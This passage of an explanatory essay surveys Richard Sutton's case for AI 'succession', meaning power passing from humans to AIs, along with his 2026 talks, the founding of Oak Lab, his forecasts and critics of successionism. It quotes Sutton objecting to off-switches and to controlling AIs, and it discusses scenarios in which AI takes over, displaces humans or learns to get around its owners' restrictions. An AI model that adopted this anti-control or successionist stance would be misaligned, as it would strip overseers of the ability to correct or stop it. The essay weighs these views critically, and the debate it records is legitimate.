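He has a point. Humanity as a whole has never been in charge of anything, and a rice farmer in Bangladesh may wonder what he would be giving up. Duvenaud also thinks that people have only weak control over their governments, but he draws the opposite conclusion. People have got by without much control because they were needed. Even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Canadian truckers who objected to a vaccine rule could drive to the capital and sound their horns for weeks, but a government with self-driving lorries wouldn't face such a protest. The rice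 farmer has no influence over nuclear weapons, but somebody needs his rice, and succession could end that need.

Duvenaud's remarks also bear on Sutton's view that people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring. When Duvenaud imagines some other race running the Earth in a thousand years, he first thinks he might not mind. Then he remembers that he has children, who will have children of their own, and he asks on which day somebody kills, starves or replaces them. People may decide to think of AIs as family, but it is much harder for them to decide to stop caring about the family they already have, and Sutton's invitation sounds less attractive if AIs might displace that family.

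Sutton's other reason for being open to change was humanity's poor record. He granted that humanity may be "the best thing that there has been" but called it far from perfect. This is a reason to want improvement, but it gives little reason to expect it from AI. The new minds would also come from the same civilisation whose record Sutton deplores. Duvenaud notes that slavery and oppressive governments have arisen repeatedly without anyone directing the course of events, and he thinks an AI civilisation left to itself might create its own slaves.

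Patel made the same point with a Russian example, citing the Bolshevik Revolution and the Industrial Revolution as two cases of change. A Russian who welcomed the tsar's fall in 1917 could still have died in the famine of 1921.

Sutton then asked how much control one species on one planet should have over the future. He recommended that people work towards their own goals and look after their families, because they have much more control over these than over the universe. He found it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go a particular way, because different people will insist on different futures and end up in conflict.

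This is good advice against planning the next thousand years in detail. But people who build a superintelligence also impose a future on everybody else, and more thoroughly than people who ask them to wait. It may also be impossible to look after a family while ignoring the wider world. Duvenaud imagines a household living happily on an acre of land, outside the machine economy. The rest of society might come to see this as a scandalous waste, since the same land and energy could support millions of virtual beings. He points out that property taxes already push older people out of houses that are bigger than they need.

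Patel meant his proposal to teach AIs integrity as a middle course. He said parents shouldn't plan for their son to become president and their daughter to run Intel, but they can give both children values that would make them behave decently if it happened. When Sutton doubted that universal values exist, Patel said he didn't think there were any either. A listener commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked why both men denied that such values exist, and suggested the Hindu concept of dharma.

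Very little depends on the answer, because people with different goals mostly share a minimum of values that includes honesty and a refusal to do harm. Doubt about shared values is also a problem for Sutton. If he can use his own values to call the state of the world bad, other people can use theirs to object to succession.

Towards the end he remarked that children will keep adopting values that seem strange to their parents. Many people find this reassuring, because they are glad that their ancestors couldn't fix medieval morality in place. Duvenaud suspects that this sense of progress is an illusion, because people who judge a society by how close it is to their own values will always see the past as improving towards the present and any further change as decline. Wiblin objected that this assumes there are no moral truths to discover. Duvenaud replied that even if there are, successors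 shaped by competition would probably care about growth instead.

### Voluntary and inevitable

Sutton said it was very important that any change be voluntary. It is hard to see at first how an inevitable change could be voluntary.

Succession can be both freely chosen and inevitable. Nobody forced people to give up their landlines for mobile phones, but at some point anyone could have predicted that most of them would. Succession might happen the same way, as a woman lets an AI manage her pension, a hospital lets one make diagnoses, and a ministry lets one draft its regulations. Each decision is voluntary, and together they move power from people to machines. If this is what Sutton means, he isn't contradicting himself.

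But people can agree to every part of a change without agreeing to the whole, just as drivers choose to drive without choosing the traffic jam. People would also make some of these choices under pressure. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist handing over work to be displaced by those who give in. A hospital director who must either adopt the machine or close the hospital has a choice, but not many people would call it voluntary.

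Consent also requires being able to refuse. If most people refused succession and this stopped it, it wouldn't be inevitable, and if it went ahead anyway, it wouldn't be voluntary for them. Sutton could reply that succession is inevitable for the world but voluntary for each person. Anybody who didn't want to take part could keep their home, income and legal rights, and stay unaugmented, rather like the Amish, who live without much modern technology in the United States.

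The Amish can do so because a much stronger society protects them. American police and courts defend their farms, and in 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin couldn't make their children attend high school. Ordinary humans would need someone to guarantee them similar protection from beings more powerful than themselves. Duvenaud compares their position to that of a monkey in a jungle next to a growing city. A unified government might decide to protect the jungle, but without one, people living at its edge would always have a reason to clear a little more.

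Sutton's argument begins with the claim that no common authority governs the world. This is supposed to make succession impossible to stop, but it would also make it very hard to keep succession voluntary. The "permissionless innovation" he had praised in Heidelberg that same month makes that harder still, because it means building the machines without asking the people they would affect. If he wants those people to be able to refuse, the powerful states will have to agree on protections while humans still run those states. States that could agree on protections might also be able to agree to delay succession.

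## Oak Lab and Sutton's public statements in 2026

Sutton's talks in 2026 were mostly about how to build agents. Apart from his June debate with Xiang Biao in Beijing, reports of the talks contain little about succession. He spoke about humanity's future more gently than he had in his four-step argument. In July he founded a company, Oak Lab, to build the kind of agent he has in mind.

### Los Angeles and MIT

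On 10 February Sutton lectured at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics in Los Angeles, at an event about AI in science. His abstract has the same three parts as his 2025 lectures. In the third, which presents AI as the universe's next big step, Sutton asks people to embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The abstract doesn't mention succession or say who will hold power, so a mathematician reading it could easily have thought that the big step was a scientific one.

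The Tech's report of his lecture at MIT on 13 May doesn't mention succession either. Sutton called LLMs a "dead end" for superintelligence, but he was less sure how they fit the history he told in *The Bitter Lesson*, because they use both enormous amounts of computation, which he favours, and human knowledge, which he distrusts. He said "we just have to see" whether an opposing approach will overtake them.

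He also played a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and finding out what each one could do. Sutton considers this kind of play central to intelligence because the baby is setting itself problems. OaK, his design for an agent that would do the same, still had no large-scale demonstration. He said it needs reliable continual learning, which researchers had needed for 40 years, but "we don't have it yet". Even so, he thought the core of a generally intelligent agent might fit into about five pages of code.

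In June Sutton argued that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own results. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he said that when a model's output is good, the quality usually comes from the texts or images it learned from. Truly new output goes beyond that material, he said, and people call it hallucination when the model is answering a factual question.

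### The break with Keen

On Monday 13 July, Sutton and Khurram Javed, his former doctoral student and a colleague at Keen, announced that they were leaving to found Oak Lab, a company in Toronto. Constantin reports that Sutton praised Carmack and wrote that he and Javed had "broken away" to follow "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence".

Keen and Oak Lab both rely on reinforcement learning and on agents that learn while running. Sutton's stated disagreement was about deep learning, the training of many-layered networks. He called current methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. This suggests that he thought Keen was too willing to improve existing methods, though he didn't say so. He told reporters in Shanghai that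 his three years at Keen had been good and had shown him that a separate organisation could concentrate better on its own research.

Neither reason concerns succession or safety. When Sutton joined Keen in 2023, he said the company planned to develop the fundamental algorithms for AI by 2030, according to The Logic. He left more than three years before that deadline.

### A trillion parameters on 20 watts

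Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about enough for a few lightbulbs. Its algorithms are meant to learn without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*.

Many reinforcement learning systems store a large amount of past experience and train on random samples from it. Kris De Asis, another of Sutton's students, illustrated the drawback in a talk with Sutton in Beijing in December, using the example of a penguin whose wing is on fire. Its learning algorithm happens to sample yesterday's enjoyable fishing trip, so the penguin goes fishing again. A streaming algorithm would learn from the fire immediately and then discard the data. De Asis said that on some video games and simulated robot tasks, streaming matched a leading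 method with about 1/140 of the computing power. When a questioner pointed out that methods with stored data score higher on some games, he said they work very well if the system doesn't need to keep learning after its release.

On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Sutton called the tendency of networks to overwrite what they know "totally curable". His solution combines the Alberta Plan's separate step sizes, which would keep most weights nearly unchanged when something new arrives, with an algorithm called continual backprop. A conventional network starts with random weights and gradually loses that variety as it trains. Continual backprop keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training then tests which are useful. Sutton hoped the combination would produce "massively superior" continual learning within a couple of years.

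The energy target is further off. Javed said on the podcast that it is impossible with current technology, because merely keeping a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He thought it could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton supported him with a calculation that assumes computers double in efficiency every 18 months. Ten years would then bring an improvement of about a hundredfold, so the agent would have to run on about 2,000 watts today:

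20 watts × 2^(10 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 2,000 watts

Javed believed that the right algorithm could already do better than that. But five years would bring only a tenfold improvement, so the early end of his range requires an agent that runs on 200 watts now. The result also depends heavily on the doubling rate. If efficiency doubled every two and a half years, ten years would bring a 16-fold improvement, and today's agent could use at most 320 watts.

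Oak Lab's success would have political consequences that neither founder discussed on the podcast. Governments could no longer restrain AI by watching for large data centres, because a million of the company's agents would use 20 megawatts, less than some data centres use, and one agent could run in a garage. The agents might still need special chips, since Sutton wants hardware that keeps data in place instead of moving it between memory and processor. But if ordinary factories could make those chips, Oak Lab's work would greatly strengthen his claim that nobody can stop succession.

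### Money, openness and safety

Oak Lab is a for-profit company. On 19 July Sutton told reporters at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that fundraising was going well but that no deal was final. Jin Yezi's record of the interview gives no investors or amounts. On the podcast, Sutton said he had talked to his hosts that day about investing. Their firm, Sequoia, had already backed Keen.

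Sutton described Oak Lab as a complement to Openmind, the non-profit he still works with. He said research needs a lot of money, so some technical information needs patent protection for a short time, although nobody can keep such secrets forever. He saw Openmind's role as sharing knowledge openly.

In the same interview, Sutton argued that transparency about advanced knowledge reduces the risk of misuse. Publishing a design does reduce some risks, because outsiders can find its faults. But it also gives the design to anyone who wants to misuse it, and if the agent runs on 20 watts, they would face few other obstacles.

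Oak Lab's method creates a safety problem of its own. If an agent learned something dangerous from its experience and then discarded the data, investigators would have trouble finding out which experience was responsible. The owner could keep a separate log, but would have to start it before anything went wrong.

On the podcast, Sutton mentioned robots, internet routing, and assistants that gradually learn what their users want as uses for his agents. In Shanghai he said that robots would help care for the elderly. He also described a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, a joint project of Openmind and Tashan Technology, where robots sturdy enough to survive months of trial and error would learn as small children do. According to Jin, he wanted people to raise robots until their minds matured and then guide them to join human society and serve it.

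A being that joins society sounds like the AI citizens Sutton proposed in Toronto in 2023, but one brought up to serve sounds more like Petersen's willing robots. Sutton could reconcile the two if the grown robot were free to choose other work, but Jin doesn't record whether it would be.

### Shanghai, Sequoia and Tsinghua

Sutton's main speech at the Shanghai conference, on 17 July, was very different from his 2023 talk there, which he titled "AI Succession" and in which he told people not to resist. In Sina's Chinese text of the 2026 speech, he says that neither superintelligence nor the age of augmented humans has arrived, and that humans should drive the great changes these will bring and will benefit from them. He adds that more of the world's minds may be machine minds in future. He still used the language of inevitability, but applied it to the technical idea of learning from experience,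 quoting Victor Hugo on the unstoppable power of an idea whose time has come.

If humans are to drive the change, they should presumably also be able to slow or stop it, which fits badly with his earlier advice. But the text is a Chinese version of a speech by an English speaker, so its exact wording is weak evidence of what he said.

After Sutton said it was hard to imagine what would happen if Oak Lab succeeded, Sequoia's Alfred Lin suggested that humans would become irrelevant. "I don't think that's true at all," Sutton answered. He expected the world to become more exciting and interesting for humans, and thought LLMs might be at risk instead. Lin agreed with him about humans.

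Sutton's answer is compatible with succession. Retired people, for example, aren't irrelevant, and many of them lead interesting lives, but they no longer run the companies they worked for. Sutton didn't take back his prediction that conventional humans will be less important, though he might not have wanted to bring it up while looking for investors.

The founders also told Sequoia that they expect many minds built to a single design. Javed reasoned that the world is too large for any system to learn everything, and that two equally complex systems can't fully model each other. His argument supports Sutton's hope that no single machine will dominate. It also implies that humans could not fully predict a mind more complex than their own, so a safety plan would fail if it relied on predicting such a mind.

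The December talk with De Asis took place on the 3rd at Tsinghua University. Huang Tianyuan (2026), of the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Sutton said the advance of intelligence can't be stopped and that people needn't frighten themselves. They could, he said, face living alongside it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. His February abstract used the same words, but he now applied them to coexistence. Huang doesn't report any prediction about who would hold power.

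Sutton called understanding intelligence the greatest intellectual achievement ever and said that even running a trillion-dollar company was small by comparison. He advised researchers not to be distracted from it by commercial applications, or even by safety, privacy or interpretability (the study of how a trained network arrives at its results).

This advice makes some sense, since it is hard to make a machine safe without knowing how it works. But early design choices can determine an agent's eventual goals. In Shanghai, Sutton had proposed that agents measure their own progress in learning and treat it as an internal reward, which would make them curious like a baby. A curious agent might learn many things its owners would rather it didn't, such as how to get around their restrictions. Researchers who left safety until later might have to remove the internal reward that made the agent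 work.

### How his forecasts have changed

Sutton's forecasts are for several different things, so only some of them are directly comparable.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | Human-level AI: 25% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 |
| Summer 2022 | An AI "not unlike human beings": about 25% by 2030 |
| June 2025 | Superintelligent agents: several decades away |
| 19 July 2026 | A deep understanding of intelligence: 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 |
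| 19 July 2026 | AGI: perhaps 5, 10 or even 20 years away |
| 3 December 2026 | Beings more intelligent than humans: possible in 15 years, without needing 50 |

The July percentages come from Jin's report on a forum at the Shanghai conference, and the AGI range comes from ScienceNet's report on Sutton's talk there. That afternoon, Sutton also told reporters that the industry's median estimate for AGI was 2040, and that it could arrive ten years earlier or twenty years later.

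His even-odds date has stayed at 2040 for eleven years, while his figure for 2030 has fallen from 25% to 10%. Some of that fall is just the passing of time. Suppose his original 25% had been spread evenly over the fifteen years to 2030. By July 2026 about 19 of those 25 points would have gone by without success. That leaves 6 points for the years to 2030, out of the 81 still possible:

6 ÷ 81 ≈ 7%

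The same calculation gives about 38% by 2040. If human-level AI and a deep understanding of intelligence mean roughly the same thing to Sutton, he has become slightly more optimistic than his 2015 forecast implied.

In his Singapore lecture, Sutton said superintelligent agents were several decades away, which doesn't fit his other forecasts. That would put them in the 2050s or later, but eighteen months after the lecture he thought they were possible by about 2041. He may have changed his mind, but his 2040 date has been stable, so it's more likely that he was speaking loosely or meant agents that people would build some time after they understood intelligence.

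### The mathematical proofs of late 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Other systems built on language models also settled long-standing conjectures that autumn.

Three months earlier, Sutton had told the Shanghai conference that today's models can't discover knowledge of their own, and that learning from human data can't generate new knowledge. But a proof that nobody had found before is new knowledge. His June argument has a similar problem, because searching for a long proof requires judging which half-finished ideas are worth pursuing, which is a way of evaluating one's own work.

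Sutton could answer that reinforcement learning deserves much of the credit. According to Jin, he had cited AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for olympiad mathematics, in the Shanghai speech as evidence that learning from experience works. A computer can check a proof, and the result can serve as a reward. This is a reasonable answer, but "dead end" seems a poor description of language models if they can make discoveries once developers add reinforcement learning.

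He gave a better answer on Sequoia's podcast, where he said computers can do mathematics and Go because the rules are known. A program working in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, can compute exactly where each permitted step will lead. Someone who takes over a failing hospital has no such rules and must learn from experience what happens when the night shift changes. Sutton thought almost no AI systems learn a model of their world and then plan with it, though he allowed that there might be an exception.

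This explains why AI would succeed at mathematics before hospital management, but it explains less about how the systems found their proofs. The Lean version of the local smoothing proof came a day after the proof itself, so OpenAI's models apparently didn't find the proof by working step by step in Lean. Knowing the rules of logic also isn't enough to tell which of countless true statements will help.

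The lack of continual learning remains a limitation of language models. Javed gave the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. Over two or three years, some learn to walk again by watching their feet. A language model can take notes about a change like that, but its weights stay the same until its developers train it again. Javed counted two models from the coding company Cursor as continual learners, because the company regularly updates their weights with data from many users. But he objected that this is inefficient and that one user can't teach the model something particular.

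Sutton could still reply that the systems have no goals of their own because people decided which conjectures they worked on. But designers also choose a reinforcement learner's reward, and he had conceded to Patel that a system can have the goal of finding a proof.

The proofs should have shortened Sutton's timeline somewhat, even if he is right about everything language models lack, but his December forecast was almost the same as his July one. He thinks the missing piece is an algorithm, and that the core of an intelligent agent might take five pages of code. Researchers can test a new learning algorithm on a computer within hours or days. Short code that can be tested quickly is a promising target for systems that can already prove hard theorems, so a language model might help find the method that replaces language models. Continual learning could still need months of experiments with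 real robots, which no theorem prover can speed up much.

### Succession by another method

People can accept Sutton's forecast, and welcome or dread it, without sharing his technical views. None of the four steps in his argument involves reinforcement learning or continual learning, so they would work just as well if superintelligence came from a language model. Some people who build such models have reached a similar conclusion. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with someone at a large AI laboratory who expected a superintelligent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said that he would prefer a different outcome, but that nobody could stop superintelligence now and he saw no other option. He was mainly afraid that everyone might die.

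In 2026 Sutton changed his definition of intelligence to the ability to achieve goals by adapting behaviour, which further weakens the connection between intelligence and power. By this definition, a model whose weights never change is not intelligent, however many theorems it proves. But a company might still give such a model control of its budget because it makes better decisions than the finance director. Succession would then have happened, but power would have passed to something Sutton considers unintelligent, contrary to his premise that power goes to the most intelligent.

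The method affects what the successors would be like. A language model learns from billions of pages of human writing and picks up some human values and vices. Sutton wants a mind with nothing specific to the world built in, so its attitude to people would depend on its reward and its experience. An agent raised in the robot kindergarten might learn to value human company, but it would not start from human writing. His preferred successors could therefore be less like people than language models are, which makes it harder to regard them as humanity's offspring.

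The method also affects how much time people have to write rules. In Heidelberg in 2025, Sutton said it was far too early to regulate AI. A society that expects superintelligence in several decades can wait a few years before writing rules. Teslo found people in San Francisco who thought AI systems might begin improving themselves within months, each generation building the next until humans could no longer control them. If they are even roughly right, the rules would have to apply to language models, and governments would need to write them before Oak Lab finishes its first agent.

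## Critics of AI successionism and their replies to Sutton

In 2023 and 2024, Sutton's critics mostly responded to a single talk. From October 2025, writers began to treat him as one proponent of a more widespread view, and they argued about what to call it, why it was spreading and what was wrong with it. Some writers in this debate never mention him, and several of the best arguments were aimed at other people.

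David A. Price's *Wall Street Journal* essay on "cheerful apocalyptics" came first. Price had sorted AI leaders into optimists, who thought they could easily align AI with human interests, and doomers, who wanted to halt it before it exterminated everyone. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he then found a third type, who asked "what's the big deal, anyway?" Like Price's optimists, Sutton expects AI to turn out well, but he doesn't base that hope on alignment.

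### Who counts as a successionist?

Support for AI succession became known as "successionism", a term that the AI researcher Andrew Critch seems to have coined. Sigal Samuel used it in her Vox report of May 2026 on a New York symposium about a "worthy successor" to humanity, a phrase closely associated with the AI commentator Dan Faggella. Her report opens with Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, exclaiming that he wants AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Sutton wants to build agents rather than tools, so he and Carson disagree even apart from the question of human extinction.

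Samuel defines successionists as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and the next step in cosmic evolution. They think AIs could become morally better than humans, so they consider it wrong to restrain AIs or even to align them. They want to hand the world over to AIs, even if humans go extinct.

Much of Samuel's description fits Sutton, who calls AI the universe's next step and has attacked the assumption that AIs should always share human goals. But his case doesn't depend on AIs being morally better than people. He also expects power to move to AIs because nobody can prevent it, whereas Samuel describes people who want to give it away. He told Price he would accept human extinction if humans were holding the universe back, which is narrower than "even if that means we go extinct".

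It is debatable whether even Faggella is a "successionist". He and the journalist Robert Wright spent about six minutes on the question in a conversation published in Wright's newsletter, Nonzero (2026), and later discussed which kinds of succession to avoid.

Teslo separates successionists, who would welcome humanity's disappearance, from "handoverists", who want humans to survive but would let AI direct their future. By that division, what Sutton calls succession is closer to handover. But his view differs from the version of handover that Teslo attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander, in which people make sure that a single godlike AI is fully aligned before asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Sutton wants many agents with no authority over them, and he doesn't ask anyone to align them first.

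### Why the idea might spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit asks why people adopt successionist views, regardless of whether those views are true. He led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment* earlier that year.

Kulveit's answer starts from a theory that the brain constantly makes predictions and adjusts its picture of the world to reduce surprise. Conflicting beliefs cause a similar strain, called cognitive dissonance, and an idea that relieves it is attractive even if it is false. When many people feel the same strain, Kulveit expects them to recombine old ideas and pass them on until some combination relieves it.

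People who build AI are under a lot of strain, and Kulveit thinks successionism is one story that relieves it, though a less common one than "it's better if the good guys develop AGI". Most of them know the argument that humans might not stay in charge of much more powerful minds, yet they are speeding up the work anyway, and almost nobody wants to see themselves as a villain. The prospect of becoming obsolete is sad, and the prospect of extinction is dreadful. People also like to be on the winning side, and they have learned from a few centuries of rising prosperity that progress is usually good. A story that relieved all this strain would make the builders heroes, put them on the right side of history and promise a good future.

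Sutton's lectures match the recipe closely. He calls understanding intelligence the greatest intellectual achievement ever, says that AI is the inevitable next step, and has promised an "unalloyed good". But an 1820s anti-slavery campaigner's speeches would match it just as well, so the match doesn't show that Sutton's view is false, even if the view is comforting.

The dates fit Kulveit's explanation less well. He expects the strain to be greatest when AGI is near and among people close to its development. But Moravec was already writing about "mind children" in the 1980s, and Sutton made most of his case in 2015, when he gave human-level AI even odds of arriving within 25 years. Neither man had much need for relief from guilt about AI that was about to be built. Kulveit is explaining why an idea spreads, not how someone first thinks of it, so the dates don't refute him, but his explanation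 may apply more to Sutton's audience than to Sutton himself.

One commenter on the post objected that it is bad form to psychologize opponents before answering their arguments, and said someone could write a very similar post about AI safety. The second point seems right, since people who believe they are saving the world from extinction also get a heroic role. Kulveit replied that he had some similar concerns about how ideas of doom spread, and accepted that he could have used several examples. Another commenter thought the psychology was the valuable part, because it showed how someone in the industry could come to want to replace the human race.

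Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, and gives his reasons in an appendix. The most useful one for judging Sutton concerns the motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the challenger has gone. Here the modest claim is that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be desirable, while the bold claim is that the succession people will get if they do nothing is good. Sutton needs the bold claim to justify telling people not to resist, but when Patel pressed him, he said the outcomes could be good, less good or bad, which supports only the modest claim.

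### Children and off switches

Kulveit quotes Sutton once, next to Moravec, to illustrate the idea that AIs are humanity's children and should naturally inherit the world. Sutton says, "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled." He adds that people guide and teach children, but they "grow into their own beings", and "AI will be no different."

It is uncertain where Sutton first said this, but his remarks to Price make the same point and are a safer source. According to Slashdot, he asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He complained that in discussions of AI, "It's just assumed we want to be able to control them."

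Both remarks are about control, and neither mentions inheritance. Moravec's lines fit Kulveit's heading better because they describe machines as "ourselves in more potent form". The heading is fair to Sutton's views as a whole, because he expects leading power to pass to AIs, but a reader who knew only the quotation could take it as just an objection to strict parenting.

The image of a button that turns off a child is disturbing because pressing it would kill her. An AI's owner can stop it, look for the fault and restart it with its memory intact, which is more like giving it an anaesthetic. Parents also control their children a great deal. They lock up the bleach and hide the car keys, and they relax the rules as the child shows better judgement. Taken literally, Sutton's comparison could therefore support quite strict AI safety measures.

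### From losing power to dying out

Others complained that "successionism" covers too little. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to Samuel's use of the word and to an essay on the subject by the statistician Olle Häggström. For Torres, an AI successionist wants people to build entirely new superintelligences that displace humanity "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Many people in Silicon Valley reject that but still want posthumans to take over, as long as the posthumans are transformed people, with enhanced bodies or minds copied into computers. Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist" and expects them to argue in public about which kind of replacement is best.

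Torres doesn't mention Sutton, who forecasts that humanity's successors may be new AIs or augmented humans and has never put much emphasis on the difference. The difference is crucial to the people Torres describes, because they would live forever only if they became the augmented successors themselves.

Torres sees these people as part of a single movement, under the acronym TESCREAL, which Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined for a group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. These include transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to gain new abilities and live much longer. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. Wanting to live to 150 is different from wanting humanity replaced, and linking the two requires an argument.

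Some people hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, in which posthumans arise and ordinary humans live on beside them. Torres finds this totally implausible. Torres argues that ordinary humans wouldn't last long, because they would be useless to the posthumans and would keep using resources that the posthumans could put to what they considered better purposes.

Sutton usually talks as if he held the coexistence view. But if Torres is right, the future Sutton describes, in which humans lose the leading power, would end in human extinction, and critics who draw that conclusion haven't misread him.

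Torres's argument is too quick, though. Torres describes posthumans who run on Dyson swarms, huge fleets of collectors that would capture most of a star's light. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so posthumans with that much energy could leave people the whole planet and its sunlight and hardly notice the loss. Keeping people alive would take a much larger share of the machines' resources earlier on, when they still needed land and power stations on Earth. Even if the share were tiny, the machines would have to be willing to give it up. Torres has therefore shown that people's survival would depend on their successors' goodwill, but not that the goodwill would be missing. Sutton has given little reason to expect it, beyond his hope that AIs will find cooperation rational.

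Ambiguous vocabulary adds to the confusion. On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took this to mean that machines should replace the human species, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the operating system. After that it no longer affects what the computer does, but it stays on the machine and runs again at the next startup. The post left unclear whether Musk meant that humans would give up control or that they would continue to exist.

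"Succession" is also ambiguous. A king's successor usually takes over because the king has died, while a headmaster's may take over because the headmaster has retired. Sutton's explanations mostly suggest retirement. But he introduced the word in Shanghai alongside Moravec's line about displacing people "from existence", and he told Price that he could accept the death of the king. Critics are right that he doesn't treat extinction as the worst outcome, but those who write as if he predicts or wants it go beyond what he has said.

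Another Häggström essay, *Crunch Time for Humanity*, suggests that the deepest disagreement about AI may be between two views of what makes it dangerous, rather than between optimists and critics. Sutton and Torres differ in this way, since Torres fears what powerful minds would do with people they had no use for, while Sutton fears what people will provoke by trying to control such minds.

### Consent

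The most common objection to succession is that hardly anyone has agreed to it. Kulveit writes that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way mainly by force or trickery. Teslo also can't see how a handover would involve the consent of most of humanity.

*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports on a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans about AI futures that Silicon Valley considers good, and concludes that they don't find these futures desirable. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) also calls handover extremely unpopular with the public, but mainstream among effective altruists, who it says have a lot of influence in AI safety and at Anthropic. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had denied a week earlier that he or the company supports handover, presumably because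 the idea is unpopular.

These polls and disputes are about handover and the loss of work, not succession as Sutton defines it, and Americans are only about 4% of humanity. Still, it would be surprising if people who dislike a future in which a benevolent AI looks after them liked one with no promise that they would be looked after.

Some AI developers accept that they are acting without permission. Teslo describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, who expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable. He said people should be angry at him and everyone else developing it, but the anger didn't worry him much: "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people."

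Sutton's best answer is his remark to Patel that any change should be voluntary. He largely concedes the objection here, because a succession that people had refused would be wrong by his own standard. He didn't explain how anybody would find out whether people agreed, or what should happen if they said no.

Sutton could add that people often come to accept what they once opposed. In 1969, a majority of Americans told pollsters that test-tube babies were against God's will, but after the first such birth, in 1978, most approved of the technique. However, people who still disapproved could go on having babies in the usual way, so only the parents had to consent. People who opposed AI succession couldn't opt out like this, because they would lose humanity's position as the leading power along with everyone else.

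Kulveit goes further and denies that people alive today have any right to make extinction-level decisions on behalf of everyone who might live later. On this view, even a unanimous vote for succession wouldn't be enough if extinction was a likely result. He is more relaxed about a handover in the distant future. Humans could become much wiser by then, individually and collectively, and he would regard their choice to hand over after long reflection as a very different decision. Sutton has no evident objection to waiting for that, except that he thinks nobody can make the world do so.

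### Preferring one's own kind

According to Lovely, Larry Page has dismissed efforts to prevent human extinction by AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". The charge of speciesism assumes that people who prefer their own species must justify that preference from a neutral standpoint.

The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected that assumption in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who study humanity and conclude that the universe would be better off without it. Williams thought that a human who felt bound to join them because their reasoning was impartial would have misunderstood the situation. The question would be "Which side are you on?" He wrote before anyone used the word "successionism", but his example easily applies to it.

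Sutton's closest reply is his remark to Price that there is nothing sacred about human DNA. This applies only to people who think human DNA is sacred. A mother can refuse to exchange her son for a cleverer boy without having any opinion about his DNA, so the reply doesn't address her objection.

Sutton has a better reply. If people can choose to see AIs as their offspring, as he told Patel, their partiality could extend to the machines. But he also asks people to take the point of view of the universe, from which it makes no difference who created whom. He can't easily rely on both ideas, because calling AIs offspring adds nothing to their claim if kinship doesn't matter, and if it does, people may put the children they already have first.

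Partiality doesn't excuse everything. A father may rescue his own daughter from a river before he helps a stranger's, but he may not take a stranger's kidney to save her. Similarly, a preference for humans could justify keeping power away from AIs without justifying cruelty to them, so it doesn't answer Sutton's objection to enslaving machines.

Critics who defend partiality also have to explain why preferring humans differs from preferring one's own race. They can reply that racists usually justified their preference with false claims about other people's minds. That reply works only if today's beliefs about machine minds are true, and nobody knows enough to be sure. The critics' strongest objection is their most modest claim, that people may decline to be replaced without first proving that they are better than whatever would replace them.

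### What the successors might lack

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander describes a pessimistic scenario in which a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. The AI isn't conscious, makes no art, and does science only when that helps it make paperclips. It erases all records of human history because they contain atoms it can use. By Sutton's definition, this AI would be superbly intelligent because it is so good at achieving its goal.

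Kulveit makes a related point without using the paperclip example. He argues that people don't fully understand consciousness, meaning and value, so if they let something replace humanity, they might destroy things whose importance they had never recognized, perhaps permanently.

Sutton answered most directly when he told Lovely that consciousness can outlast biological humans. Alexander's story describes a case in which it doesn't, which is consistent with Sutton's claim that it can. Sutton's own view that a reward function is arbitrary implies that such a case is possible.

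Sutton's research plans slightly ease this concern. The curious agents he proposed in Shanghai in 2026 would want to learn for learning's sake, unlike the paperclip maximizer. He also hopes for many agents with different goals, so one badly chosen reward would not necessarily spoil the whole outcome. But he and Khurram Javed expect to build many minds to a single design. If that design left out feeling, all of those minds would lack it, however varied their goals.

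This uncertainty should trouble even someone who cares only about the universe as a whole. The Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years. Taking a century to find out which machines are conscious would use a ten-millionth of that time, a short delay if it prevents a galaxy full of paperclips. Sutton could reply that rival companies and countries won't wait a century, but that is only a claim about how soon succession will come.

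### Sutton's company

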